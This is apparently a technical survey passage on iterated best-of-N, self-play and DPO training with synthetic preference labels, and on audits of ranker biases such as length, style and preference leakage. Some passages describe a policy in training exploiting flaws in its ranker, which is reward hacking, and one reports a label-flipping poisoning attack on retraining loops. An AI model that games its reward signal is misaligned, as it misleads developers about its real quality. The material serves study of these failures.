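Ranking errors distort best-of-N selection more when N is large. If the ranker places a response at the 95th percentile when it belongs at the 90th, best-of-5 selects it about 1.2 times as often as a response correctly placed at the 90th. For best-of-125, the factor is about 800.

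### Three rounds of five

Developers rarely sample 125 responses per prompt, but repeated selection from fewer responses can have the same effect. Let F(s) be the probability that a response from the starting policy scores s or less. The best of N responses scores s or less only if all N do, which has probability F(s)^N. If training then produces a policy that imitates the winners perfectly, a response from the new policy scores s or less with probability F(s)^N, and the best of N new responses does so with probability (F(s)^N)^N, or F(s)^(N²). After T such rounds with the same scorer, the exponent is N^T, so three rounds of best-of-5 give the same score distribution as one round of best-of-125.

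Sessa and colleagues used this result to design a training method that repeats a small selection instead of making a single large one. Three rounds of best-of-5 need 15 samples per prompt, while a single best-of-125 selection needs 125. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a review, notes that one round of imitation makes the policy only as good as best-of-N from the starting policy, and that further rounds can improve it beyond that.

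| Selection | Largest possible divergence (nats) | Highest win rate over the starting policy | Equivalent β | Chance of a response from the original top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of five | 0.81 | 83.3% | 0.25 | 4.9% |
| Two rounds of five (best-of-25) | 2.26 | 96.2% | 0.042 | 22.2% |
| One round of 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 0.016 | 47.4% |
| Three rounds of five (best-of-125) | 3.84 | 99.2% | 0.008 | 71.5% |

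The top 1% here means the top 1% by the ranker's scores. Three rounds turn these rare responses into the usual result, whether they are excellent or exploit a flaw in the ranker.

Total drift can also exceed the sum of the drifts in each round. Each round of best-of-five selection moves the policy at most 0.81 nats from the previous one. Three rounds add up to 2.43 nats, but the limit on the distance from the starting policy is 3.84. A penalty that compares each new policy only with the previous one can therefore allow much more total drift than it seems to.

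Training with DPO departs from this ideal in several ways. DPO doesn't imitate the chosen response and can even make it less probable. Its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so minimizing it can push the policy past the point where it matches best-of-5. How far the policy moves in each round depends on β and the length of training as well as N. Each of Snorkel AI's three rounds also used new prompts, so the second round improved on the first only as far as what the model had learned carried over to different requests. The figure of 125 is therefore a rough guide to how quickly selection pressure can build up.

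### Cycles and self-play

The calculation also assumes that every response has a fixed score, but a pairwise ranker's preferences can form cycles. Suppose a policy can write only three poems, and the ranker prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The policy starts by writing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. In each round, it samples two poems and learns to imitate the winner. After four rounds, C makes up 62% of its output, because C beats A, which was the most common poem at the start. B then spreads because it beats C, and after seven rounds it makes up 57%. No poem beats both of the others, so the policy keeps changing without settling on one.

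A different goal, from game theory, is the equilibrium of a game in which two language models each write a response and the ranker picks the winner. A policy at equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. For the three poems, that policy writes each one a third of the time.

Wu and colleagues used this idea in self-play preference optimization (SPPO), in which the policy competes against itself. In each round, the ideal update is

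new probability of y ∝ old probability of y · e^(η · w(y))

where w(y) is how often y beats the current policy's responses, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, a response that wins 80% of the time gains on one that wins 30% of the time by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Wu and colleagues proved that, after T rounds with η proportional to 1/√T, the gap to equilibrium is of order 1/√T. If the strongest possible rival wins 55% of comparisons and the policy wins 45%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds, for example 12 instead of three. The result leaves out the constant that multiplies 1/√T, so it doesn't show how close three rounds come.

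The guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds, which means picking one of the T models at random for each response. Developers normally release the last model, which may be far from the average if the policy keeps cycling. The proof also assumes that the model can represent each update exactly. In the experiments, Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from a few samples and replaced one term of the update with a constant. They note that repeated DPO has no such guarantee.

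*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, its exact algorithm converges in the last round, not just on average. It also proves that repeated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium of a related game. That proof derives preferences from a reward, so it does not cover cyclic preferences. Without a penalty, the policy ends up producing only the responses with the highest reward. Mixing in the starting policy at every round keeps the trained policy closer to it.

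All these equilibria depend on the preferences of the ranker. If PairRM favours long answers, the equilibrium policy may write long answers too, since a rival with shorter ones would lose. Chen and colleagues tried to correct one such fault, PairRM's overconfidence about similar responses. If S is the similarity between two responses, from 0 to 1, their method changes the ranker's probability P to

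0.5 + (1 − S) · (P − 0.5)

For two responses with a similarity of 0.9, the correction lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.545. The corrected probabilities provably still define a valid game, so the 1/√T rate carries over. The policy then approaches the equilibrium of the corrected ranker, which may still have other biases.

### Retraining on selected outputs reduces variety

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model trains only on its own selected outputs. In its example, an image generator offers K pictures and a user picks one. The user picks each picture with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so they don't always pick the best one. The next model learns to imitate the picks.

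They proved that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

The model thus improves fastest when its outputs vary most in quality. But each round also uses up this variation, which falls to zero in the limit. The model then produces only outputs with the highest reward, so it keeps some variety only if several outputs tie for that reward.

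If K is very large, t rounds of this process have the same effect as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Each additional round therefore weakens the effective penalty on drift, even if no setting changes. For example, if one response scores one point higher than another, three rounds multiply its odds relative to the other by e³, or about 20.

An experiment with small images in ten categories showed how this can create an unintended bias. The reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever category it chose. The classifier was more confident about some categories than others, and with repeated retraining the generator produced increasingly unequal numbers of each. A text ranker could create a similar bias toward certain styles or opinions if it scores them slightly higher for reasons unrelated to quality.

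Mixing in real data limits the drift. In the same experiment, the categories stayed roughly balanced when two thirds of the training data were real, and the reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that divergence from the original data stays within a fixed limit in every round if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. With K = 5 and one selected output for every five real examples, the limit is 1.61 nats. Improvement is slower, however, because the guaranteed gain is then only about 12% of what a single round of training on selected outputs alone would guarantee.

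Real data are less effective against bad labels. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested an attack that reversed the preference labels on 20% of the pairs, chosen to mislead the model. Adding a limited amount of real data didn't repair the damage. This is plausible because real data pull the model back towards its starting point, but the bad labels still push it in the wrong direction.

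Ferbach and colleagues assume that preferences never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, instead let people's tastes shift towards what the model shows them. Without outside data, one kind of output eventually takes over, and which one depends on which had an early advantage. With enough reference data, the process ends at the same equilibrium wherever it started. A loop that retrains its ranker on the policy's outputs could have a similar problem, although the theorem concerns human users.

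Developers can also train a policy to keep its responses varied. The 2026 review describes methods that optimise the best-of-N result instead of a single response. The policy then learns to mix its best responses with more diverse ones, because near-copies give the ranker little to choose from. This makes sense only if the developer will also use best-of-N after training.

### What a model can learn from its own outputs

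Selection works only on responses the policy already writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied the strictest case, in which a model judges its own responses without outside help. Such training can't create new information. It can only make the model more likely to write good responses that it rarely writes now, an effect they call sharpening.

In this analysis, the best response is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is hard. The number of samples needed depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the best response. If the model produces its best response to each prompt once in 100 attempts, the coefficient is 100. In the worst case, any method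 that only samples responses and checks their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Training the model to imitate the best of N responses comes close to this minimum. With a coefficient of 100, it needs on the order of 1,000 samples per prompt to succeed on 90% of prompts.

One variant of DPO needs only two responses per prompt but more prompts. It fits the difference in reward between the two responses instead of a win or loss, and its proof requires a clear margin between the best response and the next best. A method that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage.

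Coverage also limits loops with an outside ranker. PairRM may rank a certain kind of answer highly, but it can't choose one that isn't in the sample. If the policy produces such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of five will contain one for about 10 of 20,000 prompts. Under the ideal calculation, three rounds would raise its frequency to only about 1.2%, even if PairRM always ranked it first.

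*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much a model can gain from a round by its generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of the responses after the verifier filters or reweights them, minus their average quality before. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 50% of those the verifier accepts are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. If training on the accepted answers loses 2 points because the imitation is imperfect, the model still improves by at least 8.

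They measured this gap for models that checked their own answers. On school mathematics problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models did not take noticeably longer to reach this limit. The answers also became less varied. With each round, the smallest model became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, possibly because it rejected correct answers that it rarely gave.

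The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models had gaps below one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest Qwen-2 model had a meaningful gap. It solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller models could not check solutions well enough to benefit.

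*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for models that reward their own outputs. A single round can fail if the starting model is poor, but repeated rounds can overcome this, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n for n samples. This is consistent with the gap closing after a few rounds, because a loop can converge reliably and still stop at the limit of what the model can judge.

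An outside ranker can raise that limit because it adds information from its own training data. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank as the generator became more capable, since a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. A small verifier did not always improve a larger model. PairRM was built for ranking, which gives it an advantage over the general models they tested, but its advantage should also shrink as the policy improves. Tournaments had a similar limit within a single round of training. Each further set of matches generally added less, because the remaining responses were more likely to have won through the verifier's mistakes.

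## Audits of label accuracy and bias

The guarantee for best-against-worst pairs depends on the size of the ranker's errors, which the theorem doesn't specify. An audit can estimate it by comparing synthetic labels with a reference judgement, such as a person's choice or a known correct answer. However, the reference may also be noisy, and two sets of labels with the same accuracy can train very different models.

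### Rules compared with people and GPT-4

Hauptvogel and colleagues compared their label model's output with the original labels it had replaced. The table gives the agreement on the pairs they used to develop the rules and on the remaining pairs. The length column shows the agreement the length rule would reach alone if a coin toss decided the pairs where it abstains.

| Dataset | Who judged | Length rule alone, development pairs | Label model, development pairs | Label model, remaining pairs |
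|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 52.1% | 53.17% | 52.97% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 69.0% | 67.82% | – |
| UltraFeedback, original overall scores | GPT-4 | 56.5% | 57.42% | 56.56% |
| UltraFeedback, rescored by the company Argilla | GPT-4 | 66.6% | 66.03% | 64.45% |

On HH-RLHF, the labels were only three points more accurate than random guessing. The full set of rules was about one point more accurate than length alone on two datasets and slightly less accurate on the other two, so the label model probably captured mostly length.

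Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest that the rules did better on UltraFeedback because human judgements are too complex for simple heuristics. GPT-4 applied the same written criteria to every response, so its labels contain regularities that rules can capture. Crowdworkers differ in taste, and those who labelled HH-RLHF also had to weigh helpfulness against harm, so they could reject a long, detailed answer because its content was harmful. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the accuracy ceiling on older human test sets, including Anthropic's, at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree.

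However, people also judged MT-Bench, and the rules agreed with their judgments more often than with GPT-4's on either version of UltraFeedback. The source of the responses may matter as much as the judge. MT-Bench compares six models of unequal strength, and if the stronger ones tend to write more, length partly indicates which model wrote a response. It can't do so when a single policy writes all the responses, so a developer who uses such rules in the training loop cannot count on 65% accuracy.

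The label model can make mistakes on factual questions because none of its rules checks facts. When a user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, the human annotator chose "1867", but the label model chose the longer answer, "What year?". In another case, about reaching the dark web, the label model assigned high confidence to a long answer with several of the favoured features, but the annotator preferred a short one. Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest adding a rule that consults a database or a fact-checking model. This would require more resources and lose the simplicity that makes labelling functions attractive.

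### PairRM's agreement with people

LLM-Blender reports that PairRM matched people's verdicts on MT-Bench 59.0% of the time, compared with 63.87% for GPT-4 and 34.26% for a random baseline. The random baseline is near one third rather than one half, which suggests that people could declare a tie as well as choose one of the two responses.

Ties lower the score of any ranker that always picks a winner. If a quarter of the verdicts were ties, such a ranker could score at most 75%, and a score of 59% would mean it was right on 79% of the pairs that had a winner. LLM-Blender doesn't report the share of ties or the rule for scoring them, so the five-point gap to GPT-4 is more informative than the 59% score. On HHH-Alignment, a small Anthropic dataset on which random guessing scores 50%, PairRM scored 84.62% and GPT-4 scored 88.69%.

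RewardBench gives a much less favourable picture. Lambert and colleagues assembled pairs in which one response is better for a reason that people can verify, such as a bug in the other. PairRM scored 59.2% overall, and the best open ranker in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM, scored 89.0%:

| Section | What the pairs contrast | PairRM | ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Clearly better and worse answers | 90.2% | 96.9% |
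| Chat Hard | Similar-looking answers, often with one that misses the request | 52.2% | 76.8% |
| Safety | Refusals and compliant answers | 40.1% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | Correct and faulty mathematics or code | 49.0% | 97.3% |

PairRM's safety score is below chance. Of the 740 safety prompts, 490 should be refused and 250 answered, so a ranker that always favoured the compliant response would score 34%, which is close to PairRM's score. Yet PairRM scored 84.48% on the harmlessness part of HHH-Alignment, perhaps because its training data included other comparisons from Anthropic. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other kinds of prompts.

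The two sections where PairRM was near chance on subtle differences are more relevant to the training loop than the Chat section, because a competent policy rarely writes one good and one terrible answer to the same prompt. If PairRM can't distinguish a correct solution from a faulty one, its rankings on mathematics prompts depend on something other than correctness. This may help explain why Snorkel AI's model lost five points on school mathematics.

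The pairwise design is not the problem. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on UltraFeedback. The model agreed with held-out UltraFeedback labels about 73% to 74% of the time and scored 81.8% on RewardBench's safety section. An ordinary pointwise model trained on the same data did about as well on the held-out labels, so reading two responses together gave no clear advantage on them. Without this training, Llama reached 67.75% when it reasoned before judging and 52.25% when it answered directly.

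### Ranker accuracy and the quality of the trained model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by asking rankers to find the one correct response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The best ranker listed, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, scored 84.1% on average. It reached 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

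A section called Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A ranker does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the gap between right answers such as "red" and "green". If a ranker with a strong preference for "red" labelled synthetic pairs, the policy trained on them would learn that preference as if it were a difference in quality. PairRM's overconfidence about near-identical responses is a fault of this kind.

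A ranker's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance well in some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 rankers each choose the best of 16 responses from a Tülu 3 model, and the quality of the choices correlated with the score at 0.87. The rankers ranged from weak to strong, and a high correlation is easier to reach across such a range than among the best few.

Benchmark scores predicted policy quality much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with 17 rankers using proximal policy optimization. Rankers that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring rankers helped little because they were derived from a different model than the policy. Policies also performed worse when the ranker's training prompts differed from their own.

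LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, trained policies with DPO on the rankers' choices, which Malik and colleagues did not do. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how nine rankers each selected pairs from the same 128,000 responses by Llama 3.1 8B, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of that model on each ranker's pairs, and visitors to the site cast 12,190 votes comparing the models' responses. The best copy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original, which corresponds to winning about 55% of their comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original, including one trained on the choices of a ranker with 340 billion parameters.

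A ranker's rate of agreement with individual human votes best predicted its copy's score. Its ability to put whole models in the right order predicted almost nothing. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) reports that, among top rankers, the original RewardBench score correlated negatively with the copy's score. These correlations are rough because there were only nine rankers. LMArena also found that a ranker's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the copy's score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. A policy in training can exploit whichever weakness the ranker has, so strength elsewhere does not make up for it.

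### Random and systematic errors

Label errors can be random or systematic, and two sets of labels with the same accuracy can train different reward models. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. One set of labels always picks the longer response, while another copies people's choices but flips a random 40% of them. Both sets are 60% accurate. A reward model trained on the first set learns to favor longer responses, and more pairs only reinforce this. In the second set, the random flips partly cancel out, so a reward model with enough data can match people's choices much more closely.

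Even when errors are random, a label with accuracy a carries only about (2a − 1)² as much information as a perfect label. A developer therefore needs about 12 times as many pairs at 64.45% accuracy as with perfect labels, and about 280 times as many at 52.97%. Rules that take almost no compute could still label that many pairs, but their errors aren't random. The Nebraska mistake will recur wherever the right answer is short. An audit has to examine one feature at a time to find such errors.

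### Length

Concern about output length predates most synthetic datasets. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer outputs accounted for most of the improvement in reward during RLHF, according to a summary by Hauptvogel and colleagues.

In 2024, LMArena measured length bias with a baseline that always picks the longer response. On difficult prompts, it matched 59.81% of human votes, slightly more than the 340-billion-parameter ranker's 59.28%. The best trained ranker reached only 66.56%. But when the researchers compared correct with incorrect responses, the baseline picked the correct one just 46% of the time on average, and 31% on programming problems. A ranker that learns from human votes to prefer longer responses can therefore do well at predicting votes and badly at identifying correct answers.

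Language models used as judges have the same tendency. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took the answers of a strong 8-billion-parameter model and asked GPT-4o-mini to compress them without removing any factual claims. The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, then scored the model 63% lower. When they instead changed one important fact in each answer to make it wrong, the score fell by 13%. The two changes aren't equal in size, since compression affects the whole answer and the error affects only one statement. Still, such a small penalty for a false answer is worrying when judges are used for labelling.

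### Formatting and lists

Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the rule that counts numbers agreed with 71.70% of the rescored UltraFeedback labels on which it voted, a higher rate than any of their other rules. On the original UltraFeedback labels the figure was 61.43%, well above the rule's result on HH-RLHF. The rule partly measures formatting, because a numbered list adds a number for every item. Numbers also appear in calculations and dates, so some of the agreement may reflect content.

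The judge in Feuer and colleagues' study also rated each answer on five criteria. Its overall verdicts closely followed its ratings for style and completeness, while correctness had less influence. A rating of 50 means equal to an early version of GPT-4. After DPO, one model's style rating rose from 47.15 to 72.79 and its correctness rating from 44.21 to 54.43, while its conciseness rating fell from 28.19 to 17.02.

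### Sentiment and tone

The bias towards positive wording is weaker. Hauptvogel and colleagues' sentiment rule was right about 55% to 56% of the time on the two versions of UltraFeedback, between its results on HH-RLHF and MT-Bench. Their dictionary counts positive and negative words, so it probably misses much of what people mean by tone.

An unpleasant tone has a much larger effect on a language model judge. When Feuer and colleagues had the answers rewritten in an obnoxious, sarcastic voice with the same facts, the score fell by 96%. Few developers want a sarcastic assistant, so part of this penalty is deserved. But these figures suggest that the judge will often label a polite false answer as better than a rude correct one.

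### Preference for related models

A judge can also favour a model because of the data that model was trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then used the same three models to judge the students against one another.

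*Preference Leakage* measures how much two teacher models favor their own students when judging the same comparison. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this relative excess for the two teachers. It was 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect isn't universal.

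The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. The score was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% when they were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which belong to earlier series. The effect was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had therefore picked up distinctive habits, which the judges seem to have rewarded without identifying the source.

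Synthetic labels caused much less leakage than synthetic answers. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then used it to generate two responses to each prompt and had the teachers only choose between them. After DPO on these choices, the leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4% from the two judges. This is close to the score after one round of the loop with a language model as the ranker. The bias is small compared with many reported gains, but it could still decide a close comparison between two training methods.

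### Faults inherited from UltraFeedback

Many open rankers and policies were trained on UltraFeedback, so its errors spread widely. GPT-4 rated each response on separate qualities and also gave it an overall score. According to Hauptvogel and colleagues, researchers at Argilla found the overall scores inconsistent and replaced them with the average of the separate ratings. Argilla's version uses the response with the highest average as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response.

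After rescoring, the length rule's agreement with the labels rose from 7.0 to 17.4 points above chance, while the sentiment rule's hardly changed, from 5.1 to 5.9. If the old scores had contained only random mistakes, correcting them should have increased every rule's margin over chance by the same factor. The comparison is rough because the rules' cut-offs may differ between the two versions. It still suggests that rescoring, besides removing noise, made the labels favour length more strongly, which may have made that bias easier to learn.

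How developers filter preference data also affects the models trained on it. Lambert and colleagues describe two versions of Zephyr, an open chat model, that differ only in how the developers filtered UltraFeedback before DPO. Used as rankers, one scored 74.3% on safety and the other 61.0%. The researchers attribute this gap to the removal of refusals from the dataset.

The overlap between PairRM's training data and Snorkel AI's prompts adds to the problem. If GPT-4 misjudged an answer to an UltraFeedback prompt, PairRM may have learned the mistake and can repeat it when it ranks new responses to the same prompt. Testing the ranker on UltraFeedback would not reveal this, because the test labels also come from GPT-4. High agreement with those labels also may not carry over to other data. Mahan and colleagues trained several rankers on a dataset of reasoning problems instead of UltraFeedback.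 The rankers agreed with about 94% of the dataset's held-out labels, but the pointwise ranker did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning section.

AlpacaEval then makes the process circular by using a GPT-4 model to judge the finished policy. Li and colleagues found that a judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model. When a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a second student, the leakage score was still 19% to 22%. That experiment used imitation, and the much lower score for DPO suggests that less of the judge's preferences passes through PairRM.

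### Whose preferences the labels record

PairRM's training data combine the choices of crowdworkers, visitors to Chatbot Arena and GPT-4. These groups have different preferences, but each training pair has only one winner. If 70% of users prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones, a ranker that always selects the detailed answer is systematically wrong for the minority, and more data from the same population won't correct the error.

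LMArena's benchmark contains votes from 6,120 people in more than 121 languages, but 55% of the 16,038 comparisons are in English and only 2% are in Korean. An average over all votes can hide poor accuracy for speakers of languages with few votes.

Users can state what they want in the prompt, but rankers often fail to take it into account. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains four responses to each question, written in different styles, and a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 rankers picked the matching response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One of the Skywork models scored 49.16% on RMGAP but 78.4% on RewardBench 2, which also offers four responses. Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and responses, and people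 checked only a fifth of the questions, so some of the reference labels may be wrong. Even so, the gap between the two benchmarks is large enough to suggest that rankers are better at recognising a generally good answer than one that suits a particular reader.

### Corrections

Pairing responses of similar length counters length bias but not bias from formatting or tone. The main argument for it is the measured strength of length bias.

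LMArena's experiment provides more direct evidence on rankers trained on debiased data. One of its nine rankers was OffsetBias, whose developers trained it on examples designed to counter common biases. It matched human votes on difficult prompts 59.12% of the time, slightly less often than always picking the longer response would have. But it was among the best at recognising correct answers, and the policy trained on its pairs came fourth of nine with a score of 1200, 22 points above the original model. OffsetBias also differed from the other rankers in size, base model and the rest of its training data, so debiasing may not fully explain its results.

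Li and colleagues tried to remove the habits that reveal a related model by having another model rewrite the answers before judging. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralising style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralising format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing only the wording lowered it to 11.2%.

The result was different on pairs that people had labelled. On these, GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model more often than it wrongly rejected one, by 17.8 percentage points. The gap was 18.7 points after paraphrasing, and asking the judge to reason first reduced it only to 15.6. The most effective method estimated the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusted its scores to correct for it, which reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

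Human spot checks can supply such examples and show which biases need correcting. A random sample of 400 pairs estimates label accuracy to within about five percentage points and costs $520 at Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per human label. The sample is more useful if the chosen response is the longer one in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. A judge with a length bias will be wrong more often in the first half, because it chose some of those responses only for their length. If people agree with 69% of the labels in the first half and 86% in the second, the difference is about four times its standard error.

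Experiments with annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 showed that checkers need time and good tools. Even careful checkers disagree, so a ranker that agrees with them on three out of four pairs may agree with them as often as they agree with one another.

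## Controlled experiments with one round of synthetic pairs

Measuring how labels affect a model requires an experiment, because an audit only measures how many labels are right. The most informative experiments keep the prompts and the starting model fixed and change only the labels, the responses or the filter.

### Adding rule-made labels to a reward model

Hauptvogel and colleagues tested whether the labels generated by their rules improved a reward model. They fine-tuned DeBERTa V3, a small encoder, on a base set of pairs with original labels alone, then on the base set plus weakly labelled pairs. They tried several confidence thresholds and scored each model by F1 on held-out pairs with original labels. Random guessing would score about 50.

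| Dataset | Pairs in the base | F1, base alone | Best F1 with weak labels (pairs added) | F1 with all weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 (956) | 52.09 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.14 | 56.01 (988) | 51.61 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 (2,432) | 52.15 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 (1,051) | 51.74 |
| UltraFeedback, original scores | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 (476) | 58.30 |
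| UltraFeedback, original scores | 2,419 | 61.34 | 63.42 (1,890) | 58.63 |
| UltraFeedback, original scores | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 (2,106) | 58.81 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 5,726 | 71.60 | 73.51 (692) | 65.61 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 2,863 | 69.00 | 70.99 (323) | 65.28 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 1,146 | 65.11 | 68.28 (453) | 64.54 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.23 | 78.24 (16,622) | 75.97 |

On HH-RLHF, weak labels never helped the two larger bases and improved the two smaller ones by at most 0.9 points. With about 16,000 evaluation pairs, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and each gain is the best of nine attempts, so both gains could be due to chance.

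The gains on UltraFeedback were larger, but they depended on adding few pairs. Adding the 1,890 most confident weakly labeled pairs to a base of 2,419 pairs raised F1 from 61.34 to 63.42, while adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.28.

The last column suggests why. When the researchers added every weak label, the size of the base hardly mattered. Scores were around 52 on HH-RLHF, 58 to 59 on the original UltraFeedback and 65 on the rescored version, close to the label model's accuracy on each dataset. The weak labels outnumbered the base by at least nine to one, so the reward model mostly learned the rules. Adding such labels in bulk should therefore help only when the base is too small to train a reward model that is more accurate than the rules.

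MT-Bench seems to be an exception, because the reward model scored well above the label model's 67.82%, but the evaluation set has only 386 items. With so few items, the difference between scores of 71% and 78% has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the gain of 7.0 points is a little over two standard errors. The 78% score is also the best of 13 runs with weak labels, which the researchers compared on those same items. If 13 equally good models had independent errors of about 2.2 points each, the best would typically score 3.7 points above their average. The actual best was 4.0 points above the average of the 13 runs.

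A fairer estimate is the average gain over all 13 runs, which was 3.1 points. The five runs with more than 6,000 added pairs gained 5.1 on average, so the larger sets may have helped. But all these gains are measured against a single baseline run, which may have scored low by chance. MT-Bench also has only 80 questions. Unless the researchers split the data by question, the training and evaluation sets contain many of the same answers, and the scores are weak evidence of performance on new prompts.

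Hauptvogel and colleagues did not train a policy with these reward models. A reward model's benchmark score only loosely predicts the quality of a policy trained with it, so a gain of two or three points may not lead to better answers.

### West-of-N compared with more human labels

Pace and colleagues trained policies, using an 11-billion-parameter T5 model as both policy and reward model for Reddit post summaries and HH-RLHF dialogues, and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for UltraFeedback.

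A pairwise ranker trained on half of the preference data was used to build West-of-N pairs for the prompts in the other half, with N = 64. A pointwise reward model was then trained on equal parts of original and synthetic pairs, and a comparison model was trained on both halves of the human data. Both reward models therefore had the same prompts, but for half of them the comparison model had human labels on existing responses, while the first model had the ranker's labels on new ones.

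West-of-N matched or beat the extra human labels. It raised accuracy on held-out human preferences by up to about 2.3 points, while doubling the human data typically adds about one point. For summarization, Pace and colleagues also trained policies with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare them on 1,000 test prompts. The West-of-N policy beat the policy trained with all the human data.

This doesn't show that the ranker ranks responses better than people do, because the human labels compared responses often written by other models, while the ranker's labels compared the policy's own. A fairer test would have used new human labels on the policy's responses, but the method is meant to avoid the expense of collecting those.

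An ablation on summaries separates the effects of some of the method's components. In plain self-training, the policy writes two responses and the base ranker labels them. The win rate in the last column measures how often the reward model's choice from 64 summaries beat a single summary from the supervised model. The judge was a smaller model trained on separate human preferences.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
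|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human data | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus plain self-training | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus West-of-N | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training made the reward model slightly less accurate, so adding new synthetic pairs from the policy is not enough to improve it. The best-against-random pairs produced the lowest accuracy but a win rate 1.8 points higher than the base. That increase is close to its standard error of about 1.5 points, while West-of-N's increase of 5.2 points is much too large to be noise from the choice of test prompts.

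With N = 2 responses, the method is the same as plain self-training, and it made results worse. The gains grew as N rose to 64. Once N was large enough, GPT-4 agreed with the synthetic labels more often than with high-confidence human ones. A larger N makes the labels more reliable but also widens the difference in quality within each pair, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

**The type of ranker.** On held-out pairs of summaries, the pairwise ranker and the West-of-N reward model trained on its choices both had an accuracy of 72.5%. The pointwise model trained on the same half of the human data reached only 70.9%. Using a pointwise model as the teacher gave smaller gains.

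Keeping only the pairs with the most confident labels improved both accuracy and the best-of-64 win rate. A developer without human labels to test on would have to guess the confidence cut-off.

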